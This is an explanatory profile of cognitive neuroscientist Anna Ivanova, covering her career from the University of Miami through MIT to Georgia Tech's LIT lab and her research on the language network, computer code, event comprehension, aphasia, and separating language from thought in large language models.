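# Anna Ivanova: her career and research on language and thought, from MIT to Georgia Tech

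## Her career and main collaborators

Anna (Anya) Ivanova is a cognitive neuroscientist and an assistant professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in Atlanta, where she runs the Language, Intelligence, and Thought (LIT) lab. In nearly all her work, she studies whether the mechanisms that process language are also the ones we use to think. *Language Is the Scaffold of the Mind*, her 2019 essay for the magazine Nautilus, has the subtitle "Once we acquire language, we can live without it." In it, she quotes Ludwig Wittgenstein and Bertrand Russell, two of the many philosophers who have held that language and thought share the same mechanisms, or at least that thinking relies heavily on words.

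### The brain networks and how researchers find them

Much of her evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). When neurons in part of the brain become more active, more fresh blood flows there, and the scanner detects the change in blood oxygen. The signal is indirect and lags neural activity by several seconds, but it shows which regions respond to a task to within a few millimetres.

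The most relevant brain regions here are the language network, a set of mostly left-sided areas in the frontal and temporal lobes that respond to language but only weakly to most other tasks. In *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape* (2024), Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev review the case for treating these areas as one distinct system.

The language network's position differs from person to person, so averaging many people's scans blurs it with neighbouring areas. Researchers therefore use a functional localizer, a short scan task that finds the network separately in each participant. The participant reads sentences and strings of non-words, and the researchers mark the areas that respond more to the sentences. They then measure the response in those areas while the participant does something else, such as reading computer code or judging pictures. A weak response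 suggests that the new task makes little use of the language network. *Probabilistic atlas for the language network based on precision fMRI data* (Lipkin, Tuckute and colleagues, 2022), which Ivanova co-wrote, combines scans from more than 800 people into a map of where the network usually lies.

*Situating the left-lateralized language network in the broader organization* first identified regions whose activity rises and falls together, and only then checked what they respond to. This order addresses the worry that a localizer finds a network only because of the sentences and non-words someone chose. One resulting network responded to meaningful sentences but not to those made of non-words, while the networks right beside it showed little activity or even a drop.

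The multiple demand network is a different set of brain areas from the language network, and it responds to many kinds of difficult tasks, including arithmetic and problem solving. If the language network isn't active during some kind of thinking, the multiple demand network may be responsible, so Ivanova can look there too.

A brain scan can show that a region responds during a task, but not that the task needs the region. For that, researchers turn to people with brain damage, above all to people with global aphasia, a severe loss of both language comprehension and production that usually follows extensive damage to the left hemisphere. If someone with global aphasia can still do a task, then an adult brain can manage the task without a working language system. Michalowski (2026), in *Separating logic and language*, reported a recent result of this kind from MIT, where Evelina Fedorenko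 and Hope Kean found that people with severely impaired language can still do well on tests of logical reasoning. (The result leaves open whether those people needed language to *learn* to reason, years before their injury.)

Since about 2020, Ivanova has asked a version of the same question about large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word. Its developers usually then train it further to follow instructions or solve problems. LLMs plainly acquire language, but it takes experiments to find out how much else they acquire.

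### From Miami to MIT

Ivanova earned a bachelor's degree in neuroscience and computer science from the University of Miami in 2017, according to *Anna A. Ivanova*, her author profile on the news site The Conversation. As an undergraduate she worked for Lucina Uddin, a neuroscientist who studies how brain regions connect and who is now at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). *Anna A. Ivanova*, an entry in Neurotree, an online family tree of neuroscientists, dates the assistantship from 2013 to 2017. The 2013 start is probably wrong, since Uddin was at Stanford until December 2013 and joined Miami in January 2014, according to her CV at UCLA.

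The work with Uddin led to a paper on people who had one brain hemisphere removed or disconnected to treat severe epilepsy. The left hemisphere handles most language processing in most people, yet many patients who lose it go on to speak fluently, and about 40 per cent learn to read. In *Intrinsic functional organization of putative language networks in the brain*, Ivanova, Zaidel and colleagues (2017) studied how the right hemisphere is organized in patients without a working left hemisphere. They scanned people at rest and looked for regions whose activity rises and falls together, assuming that such regions belong to a common network. They started with a small sphere in the right inferior frontal gyrus, the counterpart of a classic language area on the left, and traced its connections in four patients aged 11 to 21 and in 15 controls with intact brains.

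In three of the four patients, the sphere connected with the right superior temporal sulcus and the right precentral gyrus, much as it did in the controls. In the fourth, the connections stayed within the inferior frontal gyrus. The links between the main regions also differed in strength between all four patients and the controls. Ivanova and her co-authors concluded that the language network's usual layout is at least partly preserved in the right hemisphere.

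The data support only this modest conclusion. The team started with six patients and dropped two who moved too much in the scanner. The patient with the odd result had also moved a lot, and the team discarded 48 per cent of his scan, so his missing connections may be due more to motion than to his brain. The team had also chosen patients whose medical history made language in the right hemisphere most likely, and all four spoke at a level normal for their age. A scan at rest also cannot show what a region does when the person hears a sentence, and nearly all of Ivanova's later experiments use tasks.

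She began her PhD in MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences in 2017, with Fedorenko as her adviser. Her thesis, *The role of language in broader human cognition* (2022), tests how specialized the language network is by measuring its response to computer code and to pictures of objects and events, which resemble language in structure or meaning. The code experiments drew the most attention early on. "Understanding computer code seems to be its own thing," she told the McGovern Institute when the study came out in 2020 (*To the brain, reading computer code is not the same as reading language*).

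She also had a continuing interest in research methods. Ivanova later recalled on X that in her first year of graduate school, she asked why researchers who relate brain activity to a model's features always use linear regression, which assumes that brain activity is a weighted sum of those features. The question led to a journal article in August 2022 comparing linear with more flexible mappings and arguing that the choice should depend on the research goal. In 2021, she and her labmates published a tutorial on mixed-effects models for fMRI, a statistical method that psycholinguists had long used but most brain imaging researchers had not.

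Ivanova's doctorate from MIT dates from 2022. She expected to graduate that August, according to her profile at The Conversation, and MIT's record for her thesis lists September 2022 as the date of issue. The record also lists 19 January 2023, which is when the thesis entered the library's online archive.

She stayed at MIT as a postdoctoral associate in 2022 and 2023, though sources differ on where she worked. Her Georgia Tech School of Psychology profile, *Anna Ivanova*, lists the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). A Georgia Tech research directory page, also titled *Anna Ivanova*, lists the MIT Quest for Intelligence, an initiative that brings together research on natural and artificial intelligence. MIT's McGovern Institute for Brain Research lists her as a former postdoc, and *Our Family*, the roster of Fedorenko's EvLab, includes her among its postdocs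 for the same two years. These affiliations may all be correct, because a postdoc can be paid by one unit and work in another. The Quest is the best single answer because Ivanova names it in her Bluesky profile. She spent part of the time building a large benchmark of what language models know about the world.

### The people she works with

Evelina Fedorenko has been Ivanova's main collaborator throughout her career. She advised Ivanova's PhD, supervised her postdoctoral work in the Fedorenko lab, and still publishes with her. Fedorenko is an associate professor at MIT and an investigator at the McGovern Institute. She won a 2025 Troland Research Award from the US National Academy of Sciences for her work on the language network, as MIT News reported in *Evelina Fedorenko receives Troland Award*. The localizer approach and the long series of comparisons between language and other tasks are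 her lab's programme. Ivanova's thesis is part of that programme, so agreement between her and Fedorenko is not independent confirmation.

Nancy Kanwisher, the Walter A. Rosenblith Professor of Cognitive Neuroscience at MIT, is one academic generation senior to Fedorenko. In EvLab's *Ev's Unofficial Bio*, Fedorenko credits Kanwisher with teaching her about the brain and the linguist Ted Gibson with teaching her about language. Kanwisher is best known for her work on vision, in which she used localizers to find brain areas specialized for particular categories, such as faces. Neurotree lists both her and Fedorenko as Ivanova's graduate mentors, Kanwisher from 2017. The reason may be administrative, since Fedorenko joined the MIT faculty only in 2019, but Kanwisher's role was more than nominal. She co-authored Ivanova's 2021 paper on how people understand pictures of events and the theoretical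 paper that made Ivanova known outside neuroscience.

Ivanova led that paper, *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, with Kyle Mahowald, its other first author and a linguist at the University of Texas at Austin. They argue that a model's command of language and its ability to think need separate tests. Mahowald had also done his PhD at MIT, with Fedorenko on his committee, and finished in 2016, the year before Ivanova arrived. When the preprint appeared in January 2023, Ivanova described it on X as "three years in the making". The journal version followed in March 2024. By then other researchers had cited the preprint more than 150 times, according to the McGovern Institute's *Researchers reveal roadmap for AI innovation in brain and language learning* (2024).

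Joshua Tenenbaum, also a co-author of that paper, is a cognitive scientist at MIT who builds computational models of how people learn and reason from little data. Another co-author, Idan Blank, is a former student and postdoc of Fedorenko's now at UCLA. The team of six spans linguistics, brain imaging and computational modelling.

Carina Kauf was a PhD student in Fedorenko's lab from 2020 to 2024 and stayed on as a postdoc. She overlapped with Ivanova for about three years and became her closest partner in experiments on language models, including work on whether models can tell unlikely events from impossible ones. Kauf is also the second author, after Ivanova, of a 2025 brain-imaging paper with Kanwisher and Fedorenko.

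Ivanova has relied on Rosemary Varley and Vitor Zimmerer of University College London for work with aphasia patients. Both co-authored the 2021 paper on pictures of events.

### Georgia Tech and the LIT lab

On 6 November 2023, Ivanova announced on X that she was starting as an assistant professor of psychology at Georgia Tech and that the final paperwork was still pending. Her formal appointment probably began within the next few months, since by March 2024 the McGovern Institute was introducing her as an assistant professor and a former postdoc. Her lab held its first meeting on 20 August 2024, the same day she began teaching her first solo course, to more than 100 students.

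Three weeks later, she received her most prominent award when MIT Technology Review named her to its 2024 list of 35 Innovators Under 35, in the artificial intelligence and robotics category. The magazine's entry, *Anna Ivanova* (2024), singles out her use of cognitive scientists' methods on LLMs. "Not only are these topics important, but they are also fun to study," she said of language and cognition in Georgia Tech's *Anna Ivanova Among Top Innovators in 'MIT Technology Review'* (2024).

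On 16 June 2026 Georgia Tech announced that Ivanova's school, the School of Psychology, had become the School of Psychological and Brain Sciences. The university says in *Introducing the School of Psychological and Brain Sciences* (2026) that the mission, degree titles and programmes remain the same. Papers from before that date carry the old name. The new name appears nine days later on *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* (Gao, Cheung and colleagues, 2026). Its first author, Ruimin Gao, is the LIT lab's research technician, and its last two authors are Fedorenko and Ivanova.

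The lab works along three lines. In its neuroimaging work, it studies how the language network interacts with other brain systems, and whether the brain has dedicated machinery for concepts, regardless of whether they come as words or pictures. This line includes Gao's paper and LITcoder, a software library that the PhD student Taha Binhuraib built for comparing encoding models, which are statistical models that predict people's brain activity from features of what they read or hear. Ivanova explained on Bluesky in September 2025 that the lab was trying to work out the field's best practices when it started making such models, and the library makes it easy to compare design choices.

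In her computational work, Ivanova studies how well LLMs imitate human cognition and whether the tools of neuroscience can help explain what happens inside them. In October 2025, *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* published Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK), the benchmark from her postdoc. That month, she and Akshat Gupta also released a preprint on how an LLM's internal representations change from one layer to the next. At the 2025 Cognitive Science Society conference, a co-author presented a smaller project on measuring and correcting language models' tendency to favour "yes" or "no" whatever the question.

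The lab's behavioural research is the furthest from her MIT work. It concerns inner speech, the voice that many people, though not all, hear in their heads when they think. The lab studies how much inner speech varies between people, whether it helps some of them think better, and whether people's reports about their own thinking predict how they do on separate tasks. Ivanova has given a TEDx talk on the subject at the Weber School in Atlanta. The topic bears on her main question because there is not yet a settled explanation of why a person may feel that all their thinking happens in words when fMRI shows fairly low activity in their language network during a hard problem.

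In autumn 2025 the LIT Lab listed one postdoc (Jin Li, who has a PhD from Ohio State University), four PhD students, Gao as research technician, a master's student and eight undergraduates. Most of them combine brain imaging with work on AI models, and almost every project requires programming. Hiring had slowed since Ivanova was setting up the lab, when she advertised for PhD students, a postdoc and a lab manager at the same time. By 2025, on the lab's *Prospective PhD Students* page, she called the funding cycle "unpredictable", offered perhaps one PhD place, and told prospective postdocs to bring their own funding.

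## Her studies of the brain

Before Ivanova began her thesis, Fedorenko's lab had found that arithmetic, music and memory tasks barely engage the language network. These tasks are arguably too unlike language to make a hard test, so in her thesis Ivanova turned to inputs that resemble language much more closely. One chapter deals with computer code and two with pictures of objects and events. In another, she looks for brain areas that process meaning whether it comes in sentences or pictures.

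### Computer code

Like language, code combines symbols according to rules, nests one structure inside another, and is written partly for other people to read. Programming is too recent for the brain to have evolved a system for it, so people who learn to program must rely on systems they already have.

For *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* (2020), Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues scanned the brains of 24 adults who knew Python, a text-based programming language, and 19 who knew ScratchJr. ScratchJr is designed for children aged five to seven, who combine picture blocks to make a cartoon character move. During the scans, participants read short programs and predicted what each would do. They also solved equivalent problems written as English sentences.

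The study included the English problems to separate two parts of understanding a program. Someone reading a program that adds the first three numbers in a list has to interpret the code and do the addition. The English version requires the same addition, so if a brain area responds more to the code version, the extra response should come from interpreting the code.

The multiple demand network responded more strongly to code, in both Python and ScratchJr, than to the sentence problems, even though participants generally took longer over the sentences. For Python, this was true of 17 of the network's 20 regions. No region was specialized for code. The language network responded less to code than to sentence problems. Its response to Python was reliably higher than its response to non-words, but its response to ScratchJr was not.

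English variable names do not seem to explain why the language network responded to Python. The team gave half of the Python problems meaningful English variable names and replaced the names in the other half with Japanese translations. The network responded about equally to both, even in the 18 participants who knew no Japanese. The test did not rule out an effect of English words entirely, since Python's own keywords, such as "for" and "if", are English too. Participants might instead have silently put the code into words, but then ScratchJr should have had the same effect, because many of its blocks have easy names such as "jump".

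Ivanova and colleagues thought the response most likely came from working out the answer. They found that the pattern of activity in the language network during Python problems was more like the pattern during sentence problems (a correlation of 0.69) than the pattern during ordinary sentence reading (0.65). The difference was statistically reliable but small.

In 2022, Shashank Srikant, Ivanova and others compared brain activity during Python problems with the internal representations of neural networks trained on code. They found that activity in both the language network and the multiple demand network carried some information about which program a person was reading. In 2024, Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University found that activity in the language areas peaks early when people read Python. To explain this, the group proposed that the language system forms an initial "surface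 meaning" of the program and passes it to the reasoning network. Ivanova's best hypothesis so far is that the early peak is a brief false recognition, in which the language network starts to respond as it would to text, but the response soon drops because the input isn't language. This would also explain why ScratchJr, which looks nothing like text, had so little effect.

Bedny's group had also independently supported the main result. In *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared real Python with scrambled code, using a different localizer, and found that code engages frontal and parietal areas and overlaps little with language.

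The two groups differ more on how code relates to logic. Ivanova told the McGovern Institute that code is "not the same as math and logic". Her evidence is that interpreting code engaged both hemispheres, whereas maths and logic tend to engage the left more. Liu's group, however, found that code and formal logic share neural resources. Ivanova and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Liu's group compared real code with scrambled code, which gives participants no problem to solve. Liu's result therefore includes brain activity from solving the problem as well as from reading the code. In Ivanova's Python data, solving the problem engaged the left hemisphere more. Both results can therefore be right, but a different balance between the hemispheres is weak evidence that code and logic rely on different mechanisms.

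The programs were only a few lines long, and participants read them rather than writing them. The Python group had been programming for about six years on average, and Fedorenko has suggested that part of the multiple demand network might become specialized in people who have programmed for decades. The language network may help people *learn* to program, even if they can later program without it. The study shows which networks respond to code, but because the team tested nobody with aphasia, it does not show which ones people need in order to understand it.

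### Pictures of events

To understand an event, you have to work out who did what to whom. Many researchers regard this as a hallmark of language, so if any kind of non-verbal meaning depends on the language network, the meaning of events is a good candidate.

In *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* (2021), Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues used 40 pairs of line drawings, along with sentences describing the same events. In one pair, the first drawing shows a police officer arresting a criminal, and the second shows the criminal arresting the officer. Both drawings contain the same two people, so participants can judge which event is plausible only by working out who is arresting whom.

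The team scanned 24 people and analysed data from 21, leaving out two who performed poorly and one whose language areas were on the right side of the brain. In some blocks, participants judged whether each event was plausible. In others, they saw the same kinds of drawings and sentences drifting slowly across the screen and reported which way they moved. This control task was about as hard as judging plausibility but didn't require participants to think about meaning.

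The language network responded more when participants judged plausibility than when they tracked movement, for both sentences and pictures, though the effect was larger for sentences. This result fell between two simple predictions, that the network would respond only to words or that it would respond equally to any meaningful input. All six language regions the team examined responded more during the plausibility task.

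To find out whether people *need* this activity to understand a picture, the team tested two men with global aphasia, S.A. and P.R., whose brain damage covered most of the areas where the language network usually lies. When asked to name 60 pictures aloud, neither man named any. The men judged the same drawings for plausibility, and in a separate test they decided whether a sentence such as "the cop is arresting the criminal" matched a drawing. The team compared them with 12 people of similar age on each test.

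| Test | S.A. | P.R. | Average of controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the event in the picture plausible? | 91.0% | 84.6% | 95.7% |
| Does the sentence match the picture? | 60.8% | 46.4% | 98.3% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent on either test. Both men could tell from a drawing who was doing what to whom, but mostly couldn't get the same information from a simple sentence. Since both tests used the same drawings, poor eyesight or a general failure to understand the events can't explain the difference. Ivanova and colleagues therefore describe the language network as "recruited but not required". It responded to the pictures in scans of healthy people, but the patients could judge the pictures with most of it gone.

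Two patients are enough for this kind of conclusion, because even one clear exception counts against the claim that a task *requires* the language network. Researchers would need many more patients to find out how common such exceptions are, or how much the language network normally helps.

The scores suggest that language might help a little. S.A. scored within the normal range, but P.R. scored three standard deviations below the controls' average. That is too low to support EvLab's claim, in its online summary of this research, *Language vs. thought / non-linguistic cognition and perception*, that people without a functioning language system have "no difficulties" with pictures of events. In the paper, Ivanova and her co-authors suggest more cautiously that healthy people may draw on language as an extra source of information.

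The two men still had some language. When matching a single written word to a picture, S.A. was right 62 times out of 66 and P.R. every time. But they had almost completely lost the ability to use grammar to work out who did what to whom. The test of events depends on that same relation, so the comparison is still good, but it doesn't show that people can understand events without knowing any words.

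Another worry is that the men's brains had reorganized. S.A. fell ill more than 22 years before the tests and P.R. more than 14, so they may have come to rely on brain areas that healthy people don't use for this purpose. Ivanova and her co-authors think this unlikely, partly because healthy people seem to put a picture into words only after they have understood it. They add that even if the brains had reorganized, the tests would still show that areas outside the language network can do the task. That is right, but we would learn less about how a healthy brain normally does it.

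### Why does the language network respond to pictures?

*The Language Network Reliably "Tracks" Naturalistic Meaningful Nonverbal Stimuli* (Sueoka, Paunov and colleagues, 2024), a study that Ivanova co-supervised, gives a reason to doubt that participants describe the pictures to themselves because it helps with the task. The researchers recorded activity in the language network while people took in meaningful nonverbal material and had no task to do. The activity still rose and fell in step across people, though less than it does for language. The result also held when the researchers removed the moments of highest activity, so it doesn't depend on people putting an occasional difficult scene into words.

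That leaves at least two explanations. The picture may activate related words without helping the viewer. Or the language network may supply useful information about which words tend to go together. For example, "cop" comes before "is arresting" far more often than "criminal" does. Ivanova hasn't been able to decide between the two explanations with brain scans. The second is one reason she later tested whether language models, which learn from such patterns, can recognize plausible events.

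In a 2023 study that Ivanova led jointly with Yael Benn, by contrast, the language network responded very little when participants sorted pictures of single objects into categories. According to EvLab, people with severe aphasia were not impaired at this either. In the published results, however, some people who had great difficulty finding words did struggle with categories based on a single feature, such as yellow things, although this was not typical of aphasia. Together with the scans, the results suggest that the language network doesn't respond to every meaningful picture. Events may be special, perhaps because they require viewers to relate two participants to each other. But the object and event studies also used different tasks, and a direct comparison would need to use the same task for both.

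### Where the brain processes meaning

If the language network isn't needed for judging events, other brain areas must be involved. Ivanova looked for them in the last experimental chapter of her thesis, and she and her colleagues presented this line of work at a conference in October 2022, in *Multiple brain regions show modality-invariant responses to event semantics*. They ran three fMRI experiments, each with sentences and pictures, and looked for areas that, in both formats, responded more to a task about meaning than to one about movement or appearance. They deliberately varied the pictures (photographs or drawings), the events (between two living beings, or between a person and an object), and the question participants answered (whether an event was plausible, or whether its roles could be reversed).

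The same areas responded in each case: parts of the left prefrontal cortex, an area where the left temporal, occipital and parietal lobes meet, and part of the right cerebellum. They overlapped little with the language network, the multiple demand network or the default mode network, which is typically more active when a person is resting or doing something easy.

Ivanova and colleagues concluded that the brain has areas dedicated to the meaning of events. The experiments support the idea that these areas are distinct from the three known networks. But "dedicated" also implies that the areas do little else, and showing that would take a long series of comparisons like the one Fedorenko's lab has carried out for language. It's also unclear whether the areas store knowledge about events or help people use that knowledge to make a decision. In 2025, Ivanova, Carina Kauf and others published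 a follow-up paper, *Semantic reasoning takes place largely outside the language network*.

Research on logic has had similar results. Kean (2026) found that the multiple demand network responds during inductive reasoning, in which people infer a general rule from examples. Deductive reasoning, in which people work out what follows from given statements, engaged areas outside both the multiple demand network and the language network. The multiple demand network may therefore not handle all the thinking that the language network doesn't.

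### Does the task change the result?

Nearly all of these studies rely on the localizer, and most give participants a task. Gao and colleagues tested whether the areas the localizer finds depend on the task. Each of their 52 participants read sentences and lists of non-words under three to five of six sets of instructions. In the easiest versions, they only pressed a button at the end. In others, they had to remember whether a particular word had appeared, answer a question about the sentence, or judge whether its content was positive or negative.

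The language network responded more to sentences than to non-words in all six versions. The team compared the areas that each version picked out using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 (no shared area) to 1 (a perfect match). The overlap averaged 0.59 when the same person did the same task twice, and was still 0.50 when the person did two different tasks. Between two people doing the same task it was only 0.13, which strongly supports locating the network separately in each person.

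The language network did respond more strongly when participants had to answer a question about a sentence or judge its emotional content, though this effect was much smaller than the difference between sentences and non-words. The multiple demand network also responded to sentences whenever the task required more than a button press. Researchers who study language by giving people a demanding task will therefore record some activity that has little to do with language. Ivanova's code experiments partly avoid this, because participants had to solve a problem in the sentence condition too.

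### Legal reasoning

After the code study came out, some people online told Ivanova that reading code must be like reading a contract. She has since tested a version of this idea with Eric Martínez, who has a law degree and a PhD in cognitive science. The study is still in preparation, and Ivanova has described early results, which could change. Martínez has given a talk on the subject, "Neural Mechanisms of Legal Reasoning & Interpretation", at a conference at Stanford Law School.

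Lawyers and other people with a similar amount of graduate education read two versions of contracts. One used typical legal language, with nested clauses, rare words and passages in capitals, and the other had the same content in plain English. The multiple demand network responded more to the legal language in both groups. In the lawyers, the language network also responded more to it. If that result holds up, it would contrast with code, because training in a difficult form of *English* seems to change how the language network responds to it.

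Participants then answered questions about a dispute over the contract, such as one between two roommates. Legal questions engaged the multiple demand network less than a purely logical question did. They also engaged the theory of mind network, a set of areas that respond when people think about what others believe or intend. Legal scholars have long argued about whether applying a law takes only logic or also depends on social context, and these early results suggest that both play a role.

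### Comparing brains with models

Ivanova has also worked on how researchers should compare brain activity with computer models. A common method is to describe each stimulus by a list of features, which might be people's ratings or the internal activity of an LLM. If the features are *x*₁ to *xₙ*, a linear model predicts the response at one point in the brain as a weighted sum:

predicted response = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *wₙxₙ*

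The researcher fits the weights (*w*) to part of the data and tests the predictions on the rest. A nonlinear model can combine the features in other ways. For example, it can describe a brain area that responds only when two features occur together, which a weighted sum can't do exactly.

In *Beyond linear regression*, the 2022 article that grew out of her first-year question, Ivanova, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compare simple and flexible mappings for different research goals. If you want to know which of two LLMs represents sentences more as the brain does, a simple mapping makes for a fairer comparison. A very flexible one might compute information that neither LLM represents in a usable form, and both LLMs would then score well because of the mapping. If you want to build a device that reads a patient's intended words from brain activity, accurate prediction matters most, and a flexible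 mapping may be better if you have enough data.

Other goals give less clear guidance on whether to use a linear model. Linear models, which researchers often prefer because they seem easy to interpret, explain very little when they have thousands of weights on features with no clear meaning. Some also argue that a linear model is closer to what neurons could do with the information in a brain area, but that depends on the model, because a weighted sum over the whole brain may use signals that no single neuron receives. Ivanova and her co-authors recommend measuring how complex a mapping is and deciding how much complexity the research question allows, instead of just labelling it linear or nonlinear.

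LITcoder, the library that Taha Binhuraib, Ruimin Gao and Ivanova released in 2025, deals with the more practical choices. People listening to a story hear several words during each fMRI scan, so researchers have to decide how to combine the features of those words. The team tried different options on fMRI recordings of story listening and found that using all the words in a scan works better than using only the last one. They also found that researchers need to allow for the delay in the blood-oxygen signal and for head movement. If researchers assign scans to the training and test sets at random, a model can score well simply because scans taken a few seconds apart look alike.

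## Her argument that language and thought should be judged separately

Ivanova also uses her studies of the human brain to make arguments about LLMs. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024), which she led with Kyle Mahowald, starts from the finding that adults can lose most of their language and still think. If language and thought can be separate in a brain, they may also be separate in an LLM, and a model that writes well may reason badly. The team started writing in 2020, and Ivanova told Georgia Tech that they used the year after the preprint to update their arguments for newer models, including ChatGPT.

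### Formal and functional competence

Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language. It includes knowing that "blick" could be an English word but "bnick" couldn't, and knowing how words combine into sentences. In one of Ivanova's examples, "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys", even though the singular "cabinet" is right next to it. A program that only counted pairs of neighbouring words would probably choose "is", because "cabinet is" is more common than "cabinet are". To get the verb right in any sentence like this, a system needs something like the concept of a grammatical subject.

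Functional linguistic competence covers the abilities that aren't specific to language but that people need to use it in the world. In Ivanova's example, six birds are sitting on a tree, three fly away, and one comes back, so there are now four. Knowing grammar is enough to see that a number word can go at the end, but choosing the right number requires arithmetic (6 − 3 + 1).

She has since applied the same distinction to her studies of code and contracts. Reading a program or contract takes formal competence, while predicting the program's output or settling a dispute over the contract takes functional competence.

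### Two mistaken inferences

Mahowald and colleagues want the distinction to prevent two mistakes. One is assuming that anyone good at language must be good at thinking. This assumption usually works well enough for people, and Alan Turing relied on it in 1950 when he proposed judging a machine by its conversation. Ivanova points out that it can fail for people too, as when an eloquent politician persuades us with an argument that looks weak on closer reading.

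She had made this case to a wider public in June 2022, after a Google engineer claimed that the company's LaMDA model had a sense of self. In The Conversation's *Google's powerful AI spotlights a human cognitive glitch*, she and Mahowald describe asking GPT-3 to continue a sentence about peanut butter and pineapples. It produced a reasonable remark about sweet and savoury flavours. They then gave it "Peanut butter and feathers taste great together because", and it continued, just as fluently, that both have a nutty flavour. (MIT News also lists Fedorenko, Tenenbaum and Kanwisher as authors of the essay.)

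The example shows that fluent text can be nonsense. It is weaker evidence that GPT-3 lacked knowledge of what feathers are like, since the prompt already stated that they taste great, and a person asked to finish that sentence might play along too. The essay also points out that listeners who treat fluency as a sign of intelligence tend to underrate people who stutter, use a sign language, or speak with a foreign accent.

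The other mistake is to assume that a model that reasons badly must also be a poor model of language. Critics of LLMs have often made this mistake, citing errors in arithmetic or common sense. Mahowald and colleagues answer that the human language network can't do arithmetic either, and nobody concludes that it is bad at language.

The two mistakes, "if good at language, then good at thought" and "if bad at thought, then bad at language", are logically equivalent, so a single fluent system that reasons badly refutes both. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is such a system, and it remains a counterexample however well later models reason.

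### From the brain to separate tests and modules

The argument has four steps, and the later ones are less secure than the earlier ones.

The argument begins with evidence from the brain. Besides the scans and the aphasia patients, Mahowald and colleagues cite semantic dementia, a degenerative disease with the opposite pattern to aphasia. People who have it can still speak but lose knowledge of the world, such as what colour a pumpkin usually is, even when they see pictures instead of words. Aphasia alone might only mean that language is easier to damage than thought, but that wouldn't explain semantic dementia.

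Ivanova next argues that predicting the next word teaches a model the rules of a language. Models choose the right verb even in nonsense sentences, where they can't rely on which words usually go together. They also accept "surprising though I know it may be", a construction that appeared only 58 times in a collection of seven billion sentences, while rejecting other equally rare strings. Many linguists had thought no system could learn such things from text without built-in grammatical knowledge. As late as 2019, Noam Chomsky said deep learning tells us "zero" about human language.

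A 2023 model trained on roughly as much language as a child hears scored 86 per cent on a grammar test on which people score 89. This counters the objection that LLMs are trained on far more language than any child hears. There is much less evidence for languages with less text than English.

Third, the authors argue that the same training teaches other abilities less reliably. They divide functional competence into four areas, which in people depend on brain systems outside the language network.

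| Ability | Evidence that it is separate in people | Weakness reported in LLMs by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | Multiple demand network | Errors in arithmetic with large numbers |
| World knowledge | Lost in semantic dementia while speech survives | False statements, and answers that change with the wording |
| Keeping track of a situation | Default mode network | Text such as "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." |
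| Social reasoning | Theory of mind network | Failure on familiar puzzles about false beliefs after small changes |

One reason to expect this is that a model learns to produce likely text, whether or not it is true. Another is that people seldom write down what everyone knows, so the text gives a skewed picture of ordinary life. Models also sometimes had the form of an expression without its meaning. For example, they handled the grammar of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but when given that the syntax was better, they had trouble concluding that the semantics was better too.

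Ivanova concludes that researchers should test language and thought separately. The case for this is strong, because a model that gets the bird problem wrong may have misread the story or miscalculated, and a single score doesn't show which.

The case for separate modules is more speculative, as Mahowald and colleagues acknowledge. They describe two ways a system could get modules. In *architectural modularity*, engineers join separate parts, such as a language model and a calculator. In *emergent modularity*, one network develops specialized parts during training. In *Thinking Beyond Language*, an episode of the podcast Multiverses recorded about a year after ChatGPT's release, Ivanova described language as an interface to thought that doesn't replace it. In her example, the language model translates a word problem into code, and a separate program runs it. But the brain is only one example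 of an intelligent system, and Mahowald and colleagues concede that a system without modules could in principle behave the same way.

### What has changed since 2024

The paper describes formal reasoning as a general weakness of LLMs, which is no longer true of the best ones. It reports that GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but not three-digit ones. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. In 2026, AI systems proved results that had been open for decades.

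Much of the change came from post-training, the training that follows next-word prediction. Developers have models work through problems in many written steps, and they reinforce the attempts that lead to correct answers. Mahowald and colleagues had written that functional competence was not "out of reach for language-based models", and they correctly expected it to take more than next-word prediction. Ivanova said on Multiverses that the field had already started to move towards specialized training and additional tools after the preprint came out.

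However, it's hard to see what result would have counted against this prediction, since bad reasoning can be explained by a gap between language and thought, and good reasoning can be attributed to the extra training. The clearest counterexample would be a model that reasons reliably after learning only to predict text, but even that would be hard to interpret because internet text includes millions of worked maths problems. It also isn't settled how much reasoning post-training adds and how much it draws out of what the model already learned from text.

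Her prediction about modules has had mixed results. She and her coauthors thought reasoning would work best with its own machinery, such as calculators and logic engines. Models do use such tools, but they also do a great deal of reasoning by writing out the steps. Proof-checking programs can catch errors, but they don't come up with the proofs. The reasoning that models do on their own counts against the need for *built-in* reasoning modules, but it is little evidence about whether specialized parts have formed inside the models.

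The case for separate tests is still as strong. A model can write a fluent proof that is wrong, so mathematicians value checks that don't depend on how well a proof reads. Even a correct proof doesn't show that the model can keep track of what each character in a story knows. In the abstract of her plenary talk to the Association for Psychological Science, *Dissociating Language and Thought in Humans and in Machines*, Ivanova (2025) presents the distinction between language and thought as a way to examine what AI systems can do, but does not assess how well they reason.

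### The case that language makes us intelligent

Some researchers reject the distinction itself. In *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, Lupyan et al. (2026) argue that language is a large part of what makes human intelligence possible, and cite the success of LLMs as evidence. LLMs learned some abilities from language that researchers had considered necessary for learning language in the first place, such as inferring what a speaker means beyond the literal words.

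Their explanation is that a vocabulary contains ideas that earlier generations worked out. Almost every child can learn number words, though hardly anyone could invent them. People who never learn them struggle to represent exact quantities. A person or machine that learns a language therefore also gets a compressed model of the world as people understand it.

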